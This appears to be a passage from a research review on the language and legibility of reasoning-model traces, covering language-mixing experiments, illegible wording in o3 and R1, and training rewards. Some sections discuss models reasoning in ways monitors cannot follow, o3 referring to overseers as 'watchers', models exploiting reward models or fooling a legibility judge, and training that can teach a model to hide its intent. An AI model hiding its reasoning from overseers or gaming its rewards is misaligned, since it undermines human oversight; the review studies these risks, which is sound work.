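English reasoning might be more accurate because of something about English, or because models are trained on more of it. Fine-tuning can test the second explanation. Barua and colleagues translated 1,000 English traces into each of the nine languages and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on each set. They compared these models with one trained on 20,000 English traces, and required all the models to reason in the language of the question.

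For Telugu, the 1,000 translated traces raised accuracy from 3.3% to 15.3% on AIME and from 15.5% to 34.0% on MMLU-ProX. The model trained on English used the wrong language in 31% of its Telugu outputs on AIME, but correcting for that would raise its score only to about 5%. For French, 20,000 English traces worked slightly better than 1,000 French ones.

So lack of practice explains part of the disadvantage in languages with little training data. It doesn't explain all of it at this scale, since the model trained on English traces solved 34.0% of the same Telugu AIME problems when it reasoned in English. A thousand examples may be too few to make up for the difference in pretraining.

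Further pretraining on mathematics in a language can also leave a model worse at reasoning in that language. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen2.5-7B further pretrained on mathematics in English and Chinese. After Barua and colleagues gave both models the same fine-tuning on English traces, the mathematics version was slightly better at MATH500 in English. On Chinese problems with Chinese reasoning, it scored 39.8%, compared with 76.2% for the original. Chinese mathematics in the training data was therefore not enough to preserve long reasoning in Chinese.

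Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained models to mix languages on purpose. They noticed that models reasoning in English about Korean questions often mistranslated them, and sometimes drifted off topic as the trace moved away from the Korean wording. Models reasoning in Korean reasoned less well. Son and colleagues therefore asked Qwen3-32B to write traces mainly in English but to keep names, quotations and important terms in Korean, and kept only the traces in which 5% to 20% of the characters were Korean. They then trained two smaller models on English, Korean or mixed traces:

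| Model and test | English traces | Korean traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, Korean language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 4B, mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4B, exam questions | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana 8B, Korean language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana 8B, mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana 8B, exam questions | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

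Mixed traces gave the best score in five of the six comparisons. The two wins on exam questions are weak evidence, because the margins are less than one point and Son and colleagues ran each of these evaluations only once. Kanana's 8.4-point gain on Korean language and culture is more convincing and fits the idea that keeping the original wording prevents translation errors.

No program blocked these models' preferred words, so that kind of disruption can't explain the results. The quality of the traces could explain them, at least in part. Qwen3-32B wrote all three sets, so if it reasons less well in Korean, the models trained on its Korean traces would learn weaker reasoning. The experiment shows that a planned mixture, with each language used for a particular purpose, can help. QwQ-32B-Preview's unplanned insertion of "undefined" into Chinese sentences is a different kind of mixture and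 may have a different cause.

### Harmful requests and cultural questions

The most accurate language for mathematics may not be the best for other tasks. Tam and colleagues translated 2,000 prompts that had triggered OpenAI's filter for harmful content and measured how often models gave a harmful response. For two models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, starting the reasoning in English raised this rate by 1 to 3.5 percentage points on Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish prompts. Averaged over all four models, however, the choice of language changed the rate by at most one point, except on Russian prompts. For those, the rate was 11.5% when the reasoning started in English and 16.1% when it started in Russian.

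Tam and colleagues also tested cultural knowledge and reported that reasoning in the local language helped in southern Europe (by 1.0 point on average) and in Oceania (by 2.9). These gains are small, and the Oceania figure is hard to interpret because English is the main language in Australia and New Zealand. The safety and cultural results show that the effect of a reasoning language depends on the task, but they provide little evidence that the local language is generally better outside mathematics.

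### Answers that come before the end of the trace

A model can word its reasoning more freely once the answer no longer depends on the wording. In Long's test, Qwen3-4B had already completed the addition in English before it repeated the sum in Spanish. Li and colleagues print a similar trace from QwQ-32B-Preview, which had to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The model reached the correct answer, (3, π/2), in a mixture of Chinese and English. It then said it would check the answer and went through the argument again. About half of the trace's English phrases come after that first answer. Those phrases could have helped the model catch a mistake, but in this trace there was none to correct.

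A model may also settle on an answer before writing it down, and the finished trace doesn't show when this happens. Researchers could test for it by stopping the trace at successive points and making the model answer immediately. If the answer were already correct halfway through, forcing the rest of the trace into another language should do little harm.

The switches that Li and colleagues labelled neutral are weaker evidence of the same freedom. About four fifths of the changes to a single switch did not affect whether the answer was right, but some of those problems may have been easy enough to solve with any wording, and others too hard for the model in either language.

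The written steps matter more on difficult problems. The loss of 28.8 points on AIME would be hard to explain if the model had settled its answers before writing. The much better results for Chinese and French on MMLU-ProX fit the idea that shorter questions depend less on the written steps. To test this, researchers could vary the number of steps in one type of problem, such as knight-and-knave puzzles, and see whether changing the language lowers accuracy more as characters are added to the puzzle.

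## Measurements of illegible and unusual wording

Reasoning can stay in one language and still be hard to follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) collects examples of odd wording from several models. Some traces are just compressed, like a note on a programming task that ends "Many details. Hard." The words keep their usual meanings, and a programmer could expand them into full sentences. OpenAI's o3 wrote stranger text in tests that OpenAI ran with Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. In one trace, it considered whether some unnamed "they" would rely only on its tests, then continued "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Other text is barely recognisable as language, such as the string "takeoffwhetherdenumg products", which appears before the answer in a DeepSeek-R1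 trace about a chemical reaction.

o3 uses a small stock of odd words again and again. Researchers who analysed its raw traces found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common on science questions than in tests for scheming, so o3 didn't reserve them for situations where it might have something to hide. A few have a meaning that a reader can recover. In several traces, "watchers" refers to the people overseeing the model. Someone who knew this could flag the phrase "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers" for a closer look, as Jose points out, although the phrase means nothing on its own.

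### Scoring fourteen models

Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the answer choices removed to make them harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Claude. He classed the other four as non-reasoning models: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models fine-tuned on R1's traces.

GPT-4o then graded each trace in stretches of about 5,000 characters, giving 1 to fully legible text and higher scores to less legible text. One R1 trace, about the products of a reaction with bromobenzene, illustrates the scale. It begins in ordinary sentences (score 1) and becomes clipped (3). At 5, "benz Sibelius" replaces the chemical name "benzyne" in a sentence that otherwise makes sense. At 7, fragments of chemistry are mixed with unrelated words such as "guilty" and "Isaac". At 8, a reader can make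 out little except the answer.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, but all of them returned to legible text in the response. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the two models fine-tuned on R1's traces. The beginning of a trace was usually clear, and later parts were much more likely to be illegible. Model size made little difference.

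Jose thinks reinforcement learning is the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. The two fine-tuned models could have picked up the style by imitating R1. Qwen3-235B is harder to explain, since Alibaba fine-tuned it on clean traces twice, once after a stage of reinforcement learning.

### The faulty host

The figures for R1 have since proved unreliable. Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, and his requests went to Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions, three times each, but through a different host, Novita. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. Only three traces scored 5 and none scored higher, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7.

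Novita also got fewer answers wrong, 28.8% compared with 40.3% for Targon. On questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, the error rates were 48% for Novita and 78% for Targon. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this gap, because both hosts received the same ones. According to nostalgebraist, badly configured copies of R1 often lapse into "token soup", a jumble that looks like words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

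Such faults can affect responses as well as traces, so it is a little odd that Jose's responses were always legible. Even so, he accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. He thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident. Nobody has rerun R1-Zero in the same way, so its score of 4.59 is no more trustworthy than R1's original 4.30.

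The grading also has problems. Jose says others have told him that GPT-4o gave inflated scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a post on the limits of using models as judges, describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Its author added in a comment to Jose that different judges gave inconsistent scores and might be penalising Chinese words that made sense in context. If so, the scores partly measure language mixing.

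### Three results that pull apart

Jose also tested whether the illegible text was useful. Two of his three results come from QwQ alone, so Targon's faulty copy of R1 doesn't affect them.

In the first test, Jose cut QwQ's traces at the point where a stretch scored 6 or more, closed the trace and made the model answer at once. Wrong answers rose by 36%. Cutting in much smaller steps of 500 characters gave similar results. He concluded that the illegible portions had helped the model.

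A commenter objected that the cut removes everything after the first illegible stretch, including any legible working that comes later. Suppose a model adding 43, 29, 86 and 12 reaches 72, writes "marinade", and then reaches 158 and 170. Cutting at "marinade" leaves it with only 72, so it will probably answer wrongly, even though the word contributed nothing. Jose agreed that something like this happens, but replied that in many traces even capable models can't separate the useful words from the useless ones. When he asked a Claude model to explain one such passage, it only reported being confused.

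Reasoning models wrote less legibly on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for trace length. But when he sampled 100 traces from QwQ for each question, legibility had almost no relation to correctness. More legible traces were more often correct on some questions and less often correct on others. The average correlation was 0.061, so legibility explained less than half a percent of the variation in correctness.

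These results are compatible because they measure different things. The cut compares a finished trace with an interrupted one, so it shows that the model still needed something in the removed part. Repeated sampling compares finished traces for the same question, and it showed that strange traces usually worked no better than plain ones. The result on hard questions is weak evidence that strange wording is useful, since difficulty could produce such wording even if it doesn't help. It does explain why illegible traces can seem harmful when all the questions are pooled, because hard questions produce both more strange text and more wrong answers.

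The commenter who had questioned the judges also gave QwQ whole traces and checked whether each one raised its accuracy. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length. Longer reasoning seems to have helped, and longer traces also contain more strange text.

### Useful, vestigial or drifted

The most worrying interpretation of such text is that it helps the model reason in a way humans can't follow. The model might pack information into strange words or reason in concepts that have no ordinary name. Jose considers this unlikely, since a better way of reasoning should have produced more correct answers. But a near-zero correlation between illegibility and correctness is also consistent with a code that is only as good as English, which would be just as hard to monitor as a better one.

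Another possibility is that the words are by-products that reinforcement learning made more likely only because they appeared in outputs with correct answers. Caleb Biddulph, who named this idea "vestigial reasoning", uses the term for words that are useless to the finished model. Jose uses it more loosely, for words that carry no reasoning but trigger the next useful step. Biddulph replied that removing useless words could still hurt performance, because the model would be given a kind of text it had never been trained on. In his example, the accuracy of a model that decides loan applications fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning. He thinks the drop happened because the situation was unfamiliar to the model.

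Researchers could separate these readings by deleting the strange words from a set of traces, fine-tuning the model on the edited traces until it was used to them, and then measuring its accuracy. Accuracy should stay lower if the words carried information and recover if the model had only grown accustomed to them. One commenter gave a 90% probability that the loss would be no more than 3% for any of Jose's models. Jose expected a larger loss for traces as strange as o3's. He had wanted to run such an experiment but never did.

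Alternatively, the wording may be a private shorthand that drifted because nothing kept it stable. People's hurried notes to themselves change in the same way, and may be readable only to the writer. This explanation fits words like "watchers" well, but not long runs of "disclaim disclaim", which may have a separate cause. A researcher with access to versions of o3 from before its safety training reported that they already used the odd vocabulary but repeated words much less often. If that holds beyond the few traces that have been released, rewards for correct answers produced the vocabulary, and later training increased the repetition.

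The repetition doesn't look useful. When a commentator gave o3 a string of words it often uses and asked what they meant, it tried ciphers and anagrams, then began repeating the words, writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times. It never recognised the words as ones it often uses. A model may be able to use a word without being able to explain it, so this is only weak evidence against the words having a hidden meaning.

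### Attempts to train useful gibberish

Some researchers have tried to produce illegible but useful reasoning on purpose. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), a team from the SPAR research programme took small models already fine-tuned on R1's traces and trained them on mathematics problems. The most effective method combined a higher sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more frequent, with a reward for unpredictable text. The traces filled with fragments of code and foreign scripts, while accuracy held steady or rose.

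The arithmetic stayed readable. In one problem, a girl needs 800 dollars for a phone, gets 240 for her old one and earns 80 a week. The trace is full of gibberish but still contains the steps 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 ÷ 80 = 7. The team concluded that the model had learned to ignore the gibberish.

Some strange tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across runs with different random seeds. Chance drift should have produced different tokens each time, so something in the original model must have made these likely. However, the high temperature was artificial and also damaged the responses, so the gibberish may have little in common with o3's.

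The team also tried to force compression by rewarding traces that matched a fixed number of tokens. With a budget of 50, the model mostly stopped calculating and padded its trace to the right length. Asked by how many metres one runner beats another, it stated three times that the answer was 14, when the correct answer is 56. In another run, the budget shrank gradually. Traces came down to about 180 tokens and the remaining reasoning was generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. A budget that is too large may be more likely to cause gibberish than one that is too small. A commenter who had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on forecasting questions said that its traces were normal when he required about 600 tokens and complete gibberish at about 1,600. He suspected that the model was filling space, but he had deleted his logs.

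*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a more direct attempt, which also failed. The researcher rewarded a small model for correct answers and for working that didn't look like human mathematics. Sometimes the model found ways to fool the program that judged its working. After the researcher strengthened that program, the model failed to find reasoning that was both illegible and helpful, even after about 4,000 training steps and a billion tokens. These experiments make it less likely that useful private codes arise easily, but the models were small, and a larger model trained for much longer might develop one.

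### Whether efficiency favours ordinary language

A commentator who read hundreds of traces from open models disputes the common expectation that traces will become illegible because models develop a denser language to save tokens. His main example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a penalty on length. Its sentences lose verbs and spaces as a trace goes on, and in a puzzle about events named after animals, it abbreviated the names. But "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while the abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. A whole passage of this shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out in full.

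A code designed to save tokens wouldn't make words take more tokens. But people do shorten words when they write notes by hand or type in a hurry, and the model had seen plenty of such notes in pretraining. Another trace contained a Chinese phrase with one wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People typing Chinese phonetically can easily make this mistake, but a model that doesn't type has no reason to make it except imitation. Both examples support the explanation that the model inherited these habits from human writing. The commentator expects costs and good training methods to work against any idiom less efficient than ordinary language. He treats o3's repetition as a defect that better training would remove.

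Other commentators reply that training on outcomes alone gives a model no incentive to keep to legible English, so its wording will change unless the developer prevents it. They don't claim that o3's wording is efficient. As evidence, they cite R1-Zero, whose traces DeepSeek itself found hard to read, and a Meta report on a coding model. In that report, gibberish usually declined early in reinforcement learning because it lowered rewards, but it could increase later if some traces containing it succeeded. Even if English is more efficient, training may never return a model to it from a strange style that works well enough.

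This reply is hard for outsiders to test. Its supporters can treat an illegible trace as the default result and attribute a legible one to some countermeasure, and few developers publish enough for anyone to check. Opponents can likewise blame any illegible trace on faulty training.

### What a readable trace would imply

If outcome-only training does tend to make traces illegible, an unusually readable trace is evidence that something else shaped it, such as a reward for clear reasoning, fine-tuning on clean traces or spillover from the response. Some commentators say Claude's traces are written in the same friendly, well-formed English as its responses, without even the clipped phrases that a length penalty would encourage. They infer that Anthropic's training put pressure on the traces, deliberately or through spillover, but style alone isn't enough to determine which kind of training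 produced it.

Claude's readability may have other explanations. Jose suggests that the Claude models may have had less reinforcement learning for long reasoning than their competitors, since they gained less from long reasoning. Claude may also have already had a readable style when reinforcement learning began, and rewards for correct answers would not have favored a different one. Claude's traces are not always readable, though. In Anthropic's transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos 5, the reasoning became incomprehensible during long attempts at a card puzzle.

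Readable traces are also common outside Anthropic. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model score traces on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether a trace includes all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored high on both. This makes o3 look more like an exception, though the scores don't show how much developers had done to keep the other models readable.

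Coverage matters because a trace can be legible and still leave out the steps that produced the answer, and every step can be present in a trace full of stray text, like the one about the phone. If Jose is right that strange wording adds little to accuracy, developers could train models to write clearly without losing much accuracy. But he warns that this training might teach a model to make its reasoning look good in other ways without changing how it reaches its answers.

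## Training records: rewards and data that act on the reasoning text

A reader usually can't tell from a trace whether the developer trained the model to write that way. The reader needs a record of the training, and DeepSeek published an unusually full one in *DeepSeek-R1* and its supplement. Other developers have since described their own rewards for the language of the trace. Makers of closed models have mostly just stated what they do or intend to do.

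### R1-Zero's bare reward

Guo and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero during training only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside tags, so that they could watch the reasoning develop with little interference. They avoided using a neural network to score reasoning tasks because, in their experience, a model trained for long enough learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

The style of the traces changed anyway. The researchers counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their frequency rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. No reward was given directly for using these words, so this style may well have spread because it helped the model reach correct answers.

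The surge may also have other causes. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens, and the outputs became much longer. Longer traces contain more of every common word, so some of the surge may come from length alone. The base model's pretraining data also contained plenty of reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models on ordinary web pages, so reinforcement learning may have amplified a pattern the model had already learned.

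### Editing the traces for R1

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model, but started by fine-tuning it on a few thousand traces that people and models had edited for style. Guo and colleagues describe the process in the supplement:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each problem.
2. Programs discarded traces with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style, and a language model used these as examples for rewriting more.
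4. DeepSeek-V3 tidied the reasoning and the summaries, with an instruction to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.
5. Annotators checked what the models had written.

The steps of the reasoning came from a model that had learned by getting answers right, but much of the wording came from editors. Guo and colleagues say their motive was mainly commercial, since users find a trace more engaging when it reads like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues attribute this style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and warn that it may lead users to trust the model too much. The switch to "I" is one of the few features of any model's traces with a documented cause other than training for accuracy.

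It is hard to tell whether the editing reduced accuracy. After this first round of fine-tuning, the model solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, but it had not gone through R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME but did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The two models' training differs in so many ways that these gaps may have other causes.

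### A reward for the share of words

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added the language consistency reward:

*R*_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek adds this number to the rest of the reward. In a trace of 1,000 words, a 200-word passage in the wrong language lowers the reward by 0.2, while four stray words lower it by 0.004. The reward therefore mainly discourages long passages in the wrong language. This may help explain why Li and colleagues found that R1 mixed languages in more Chinese problems than R1-Zero did, but that its share of tokens outside Chinese was less than half of R1-Zero's. By their count, R1's share was 0.38%, which would already earn a reward of about 0.996.

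The explanation is incomplete because GRPO compares outputs with one another. If all of them are correct, even a small difference in language can determine which outputs training favours.

### Traces for ordinary requests

DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model again, on the same roughly 800,000 examples it used for its smaller models. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, with traces sampled from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues kept only traces with correct answers, and they removed even correct traces if they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

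For some of the other requests, such as writing and factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the trace following guidelines that called for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. It also had to begin the trace by working out who the user was and what they needed, including unstated needs. In one example, the user asks for a short poem that ends with the words "was tentacles all along". The trace restates this request, then covers a theme, a rhyme scheme and how to build up to the last line.

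Guo and colleagues report that such traces made the model better at interpreting requests, partly because they draw attention to constraints on format. This is relevant to Long's puzzle about why a model obeys instructions about its thinking, because R1 learned by imitation to start a trace by considering what the user wants. As far as Guo and colleagues describe them, the examples weren't about obeying instructions on how to think, but they did teach R1 to consider the user's wishes in its trace without any reward for doing so or spillover from the response.

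DeepSeek's scores at each stage suggest that this kind of training matters for following instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests this ability, R1-Zero scored 46.6. The first fine-tuned version of R1 scored 71.7, and the first round of reinforcement learning raised this only to 72.0. The second fine-tuning raised it to 78.1, and the final stage to 83.3. Fu and colleagues similarly found that rewarding correct mathematics did little or nothing to improve instruction-following.

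### Two reward models in the last stage

The final stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. It kept the rewards for accuracy, format and language, and for the last 400 steps it added two reward models for general requests.

The first of these scores the helpfulness of the final summary only, which Guo and colleagues chose to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model, which they trained on outputs labelled safe or unsafe, also evaluates the trace to catch harmful content there. Mowshowitz's rule would forbid including the trace in that evaluation.

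Three terms in R1's reward score the trace, one each for tags, language and safety. Only the safety term judges the trace's content, and it had a limited role. DeepSeek used 12,000 safety prompts in this stage, compared with 66,000 for helpfulness.

Guo and colleagues kept this part short because longer training on the preference rewards led the model to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. This is the closest DeepSeek comes to evidence of spillover, since training aimed at the summary hurt performance on a task that depends on long reasoning. But the training may have harmed the final code rather than the trace, and Guo and colleagues don't compare traces from before and after it.

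### The ablation on a 7B model

The small-model trial of the language consistency reward was an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Guo and colleagues ran it on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The reward stopped the language from drifting but slightly lowered coding accuracy. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark was about the same with and without the reward.

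The trial is good evidence that the reward works. It also shows that filtering fine-tuning traces for language is not enough to keep a model in one language, because DeepSeek had already done this and the model still drifted.

The ablation is much weaker evidence for the common claim that mixing languages improves reasoning. The evidence is a slight drop on one coding benchmark in one small model, with no matching drop in mathematics. Even that drop may have little to do with language, because any extra term in the reward makes training favour some outputs for reasons other than accuracy, which could slow learning a little whatever the term measures. A useful control would reward something irrelevant, such as using semicolons, and check whether the coding score fell by as much.

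### Mistral's soft reward

The French company Mistral describes a similar reward in *Magistral* (2025), the paper on its first reasoning models. Mistral trained the larger one, Magistral Medium, from an existing model of its own, using only reinforcement learning and no traces from other reasoning models. In early experiments with no language constraint, the outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. They still made sense, but Mistral considered them undesirable for users.

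To prevent the mixing, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. During training, a program removed formulas and code, then identified the language of the problem, the trace and the answer separately. If all three matched, the output earned an extra 0.1, on top of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. The program assigns one language to each part as a whole, so a few foreign words in a long trace would probably not affect the reward.

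The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, also asked for the trace in the user's language, so the reward and the instruction acted together. Mistral still includes a similar language instruction in the default prompt for its reasoning models. During training, the same system prompt also told the model to be as casual and as long as it wanted. According to *Magistral*, this wording made the outputs more varied, which helped the model explore. Part of the casual style in these traces therefore comes from an instruction that Mistral kept because it helped training.

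Mistral reports that the model followed the user's language closely, with little mixing and no loss of reasoning performance, and that it could also reason in languages outside the translated set.

### M-Thinker's strict penalty

Researchers in Beijing and at Tencent found that a soft reward can fail completely. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B models on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They call the resulting models M-Thinker. They penalised any output whose trace or answer was not entirely in the language of the question, and they compared this with their own version of Mistral's reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, later used another strict scheme. For a correctly formatted output that answers a non-English question, the rewards are:

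| Output | Soft reward | M-Thinker | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the question's language | 1.0 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Correct, in English | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, in the question's language | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, in English | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The soft reward scores a correct answer in English far higher than a wrong one in French, while both strict schemes score the wrong French answer higher. M-Thinker's bonus of up to 1 depends on how well the trace's intermediate results match those of a correct English trace by the same model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

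Switching to English increases the average soft reward if it raises the share of problems solved by more than about 11 percentage points. A model that solves a share *p* of problems in English and *q* in the question's language gets an average reward of 0.9*p* in English and 0.9*q* + 0.1 in the question's language.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on MMATH, a set of 374 problems in ten languages. The table gives averages over the five training languages. An output counts as consistent if its trace and answer are both entirely in the question's language.

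| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B consistent | 7B accuracy | 7B consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distilled model | 34.8% | 6.0% | 58.6% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy reward only | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Soft language reward | 46.8% | 0.0% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% | 99.2% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 42.7% | 99.5% | 61.8% | 99.4% |

The soft reward made no difference to the small model's language. In the larger model, it worked for every training language except Korean, where language consistency stayed at zero. Korean also had the 7B model's largest gap between accuracy-only training and the first round of M-Thinker. That gap was 13 points, which fits the threshold of about 11. The small model fits the threshold less well, because it answered Portuguese questions in English even though its gap for Portuguese was only about 7 points. The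 gaps may have been larger on the training problems and early in training.

Zhang and colleagues write that their method "almost overcomes the trade-off" between consistency and accuracy, because M-Thinker after two rounds gets more answers right in the user's language than the original models did in any language. But the original models had no reinforcement learning. After one round, the 1.5B version of M-Thinker was about 14 points behind a model trained on the same data for accuracy alone, and the 7B version was 9 points behind. A second round, which the accuracy-only models didn't receive, narrowed these gaps to 7 and 4 points.

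In one of their ablations, removing only the language penalty from the small M-Thinker model raised its accuracy from 35.6% to 50.2% and lowered its consistency from 99.2% to zero. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, *Cross-lingual Collapse* also found that a language reward reduced drift but greatly lowered accuracy.

The runs with only an accuracy reward are some of the best evidence that training can select a language because it is useful. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on traces in the user's language, after which 24% of the small model's outputs and 14% of the larger one's were consistent with that language. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy reduced both figures to zero. Separate runs developed the same language preference, and penalising it lowered accuracy, as expected if the preferred language is useful.

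The results for languages outside the training set fit this explanation. The models also ended up answering Spanish questions in English every time. On Chinese questions, where the original models already reasoned well, the 7B model stayed in Chinese for 86% of outputs and the 1.5B model for 55%. English is useful to these models largely because DeepSeek trained them on so many English traces, and the accuracy reward then eliminated the remaining traces in other languages.

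These results don't show that mixing languages helps. The accuracy-only models moved towards reasoning entirely in English, and on English questions the small model stayed in English in 99.6% of outputs. Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse models do on Japanese or Thai questions when they give up English, not what QwQ-32B-Preview gains by writing "undefined" in a Chinese sentence.

Strict training also carried over unevenly to other languages. After the second round, the small M-Thinker model kept to the question's language in 98% of outputs for Spanish and 99% for Vietnamese, but only 11% for Arabic. Mistral observed that its model could reason in arbitrary languages, but this may not hold for much smaller models.

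### R3S and the remaining gap

Liu and colleagues argue that a wrong answer to a Thai question is ambiguous because the model may have misunderstood the Thai, reasoned badly in Thai, or been unable to solve the problem in any language. A reward for correct answers does not distinguish between these failures. R3S is meant to separate them in three steps.

The model first attempts each problem in English. If it solves the problem reliably, it translates the problem into the target language and tries to solve its own translation, again reasoning in English. A translation earns a reward if at least one attempt succeeds. Using only problems the model can solve in English reduced the share of good translations that went unrewarded from 31.3% to 5.2%. Ordinary translation scores are too forgiving for this purpose. In one example, a translation that changed "parallelogram" to "quadrilateral" scored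 0.872 on a standard metric, while the correct translation scored 0.831.

In the last step, the model solves the translated problems while reasoning in the target language. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model tries again with the first 200 or so tokens of one of its own correct English traces as a hint. Without a correct attempt, training would have no successful reasoning in that language to reinforce.

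Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same benchmark and the same five languages. The table shows average accuracy, with the share of traces in the question's language in brackets:

| Model | Accuracy reward only | Soft reward | M-Thinker | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.9% (1.3%) | 32.0% (81.0%) | 29.9% (99.7%) | 36.2% (99.9%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1% (0.0%) | 36.7% (99.9%) | 36.8% (99.9%) | 47.4% (100.0%) |
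| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% (0.0%) | 55.6% (99.9%) | 55.9% (99.9%) | 63.7% (100.0%) |

For the two Qwen3 models, R3S was about as accurate as training for accuracy alone, even though its models reasoned in the user's language. For the distilled model, it was about 6 points behind. The comparison somewhat favours R3S, because its models were also trained on translation and English problem-solving. On English questions, the R3S version of Qwen3-4B gave a correct answer in English 68.8% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the accuracy-only version. After R3S training, the gap between English and the other five languages was still 5 points for Qwen3-4B, 11 for Qwen3-1.7B and 16 for the distilled model. Some of that gap will come from differences in understanding the questions rather than in reasoning.

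The soft reward worked far better here than for Zhang and colleagues, who got no consistent outputs from the same 1.5B model. The two groups used different training problems and may have started from different checkpoints. In both experiments, the soft reward failed for Korean in one of the distilled models, so the failures aren't due only to chance.

Language rewards can also lower scores on English questions. The untrained Qwen3-4B gave correct answers in English to 51.4% of English questions. That share fell to 39.7% with the soft reward and to 25.2% with M-Thinker's reward. The measure combines accuracy and language, so the models may have reasoned less well in English or answered in another language.

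In these experiments, keeping a trace in the user's language lowered scores by between zero and about 15 points. The drop is largest for small models in languages they have had little training in. It shrinks with better training, as expected if much of the advantage of English comes from models having had more training in it.

### What the makers of closed models have disclosed

Closed models have no published pipeline to check, so it matters whether a company is stating a policy or reporting what happened in training.

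In a March 2025 passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI recommended that developers of frontier models put no strong optimisation pressure directly on the trace. It had found that training a trace to meet specific criteria, such as not thinking about cheating, could improve performance at first, but did not stop all misbehaviour and could teach the model to hide its intent. OpenAI was advising the industry, not describing how it had trained any particular model.

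Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, reports that Anthropic did not apply its standard character training, which shapes Claude's personality, to the model's thought process. The company wanted to let the model think whatever it needed to reach the answer. It warned users that the traces would therefore sound more detached and less personal than Claude's responses.

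That statement counts against the idea that Anthropic deliberately trained this model's traces to sound friendly. But it covers only one kind of training and one model, and it doesn't cover how Anthropic wrote or chose the traces for fine-tuning. If the traces did sound more detached, as Anthropic says, any spillover from character training was incomplete.

Later disclosures show that practice can depart from intention. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects them from Anthropic's risk reports and system cards. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and it lists three cases:

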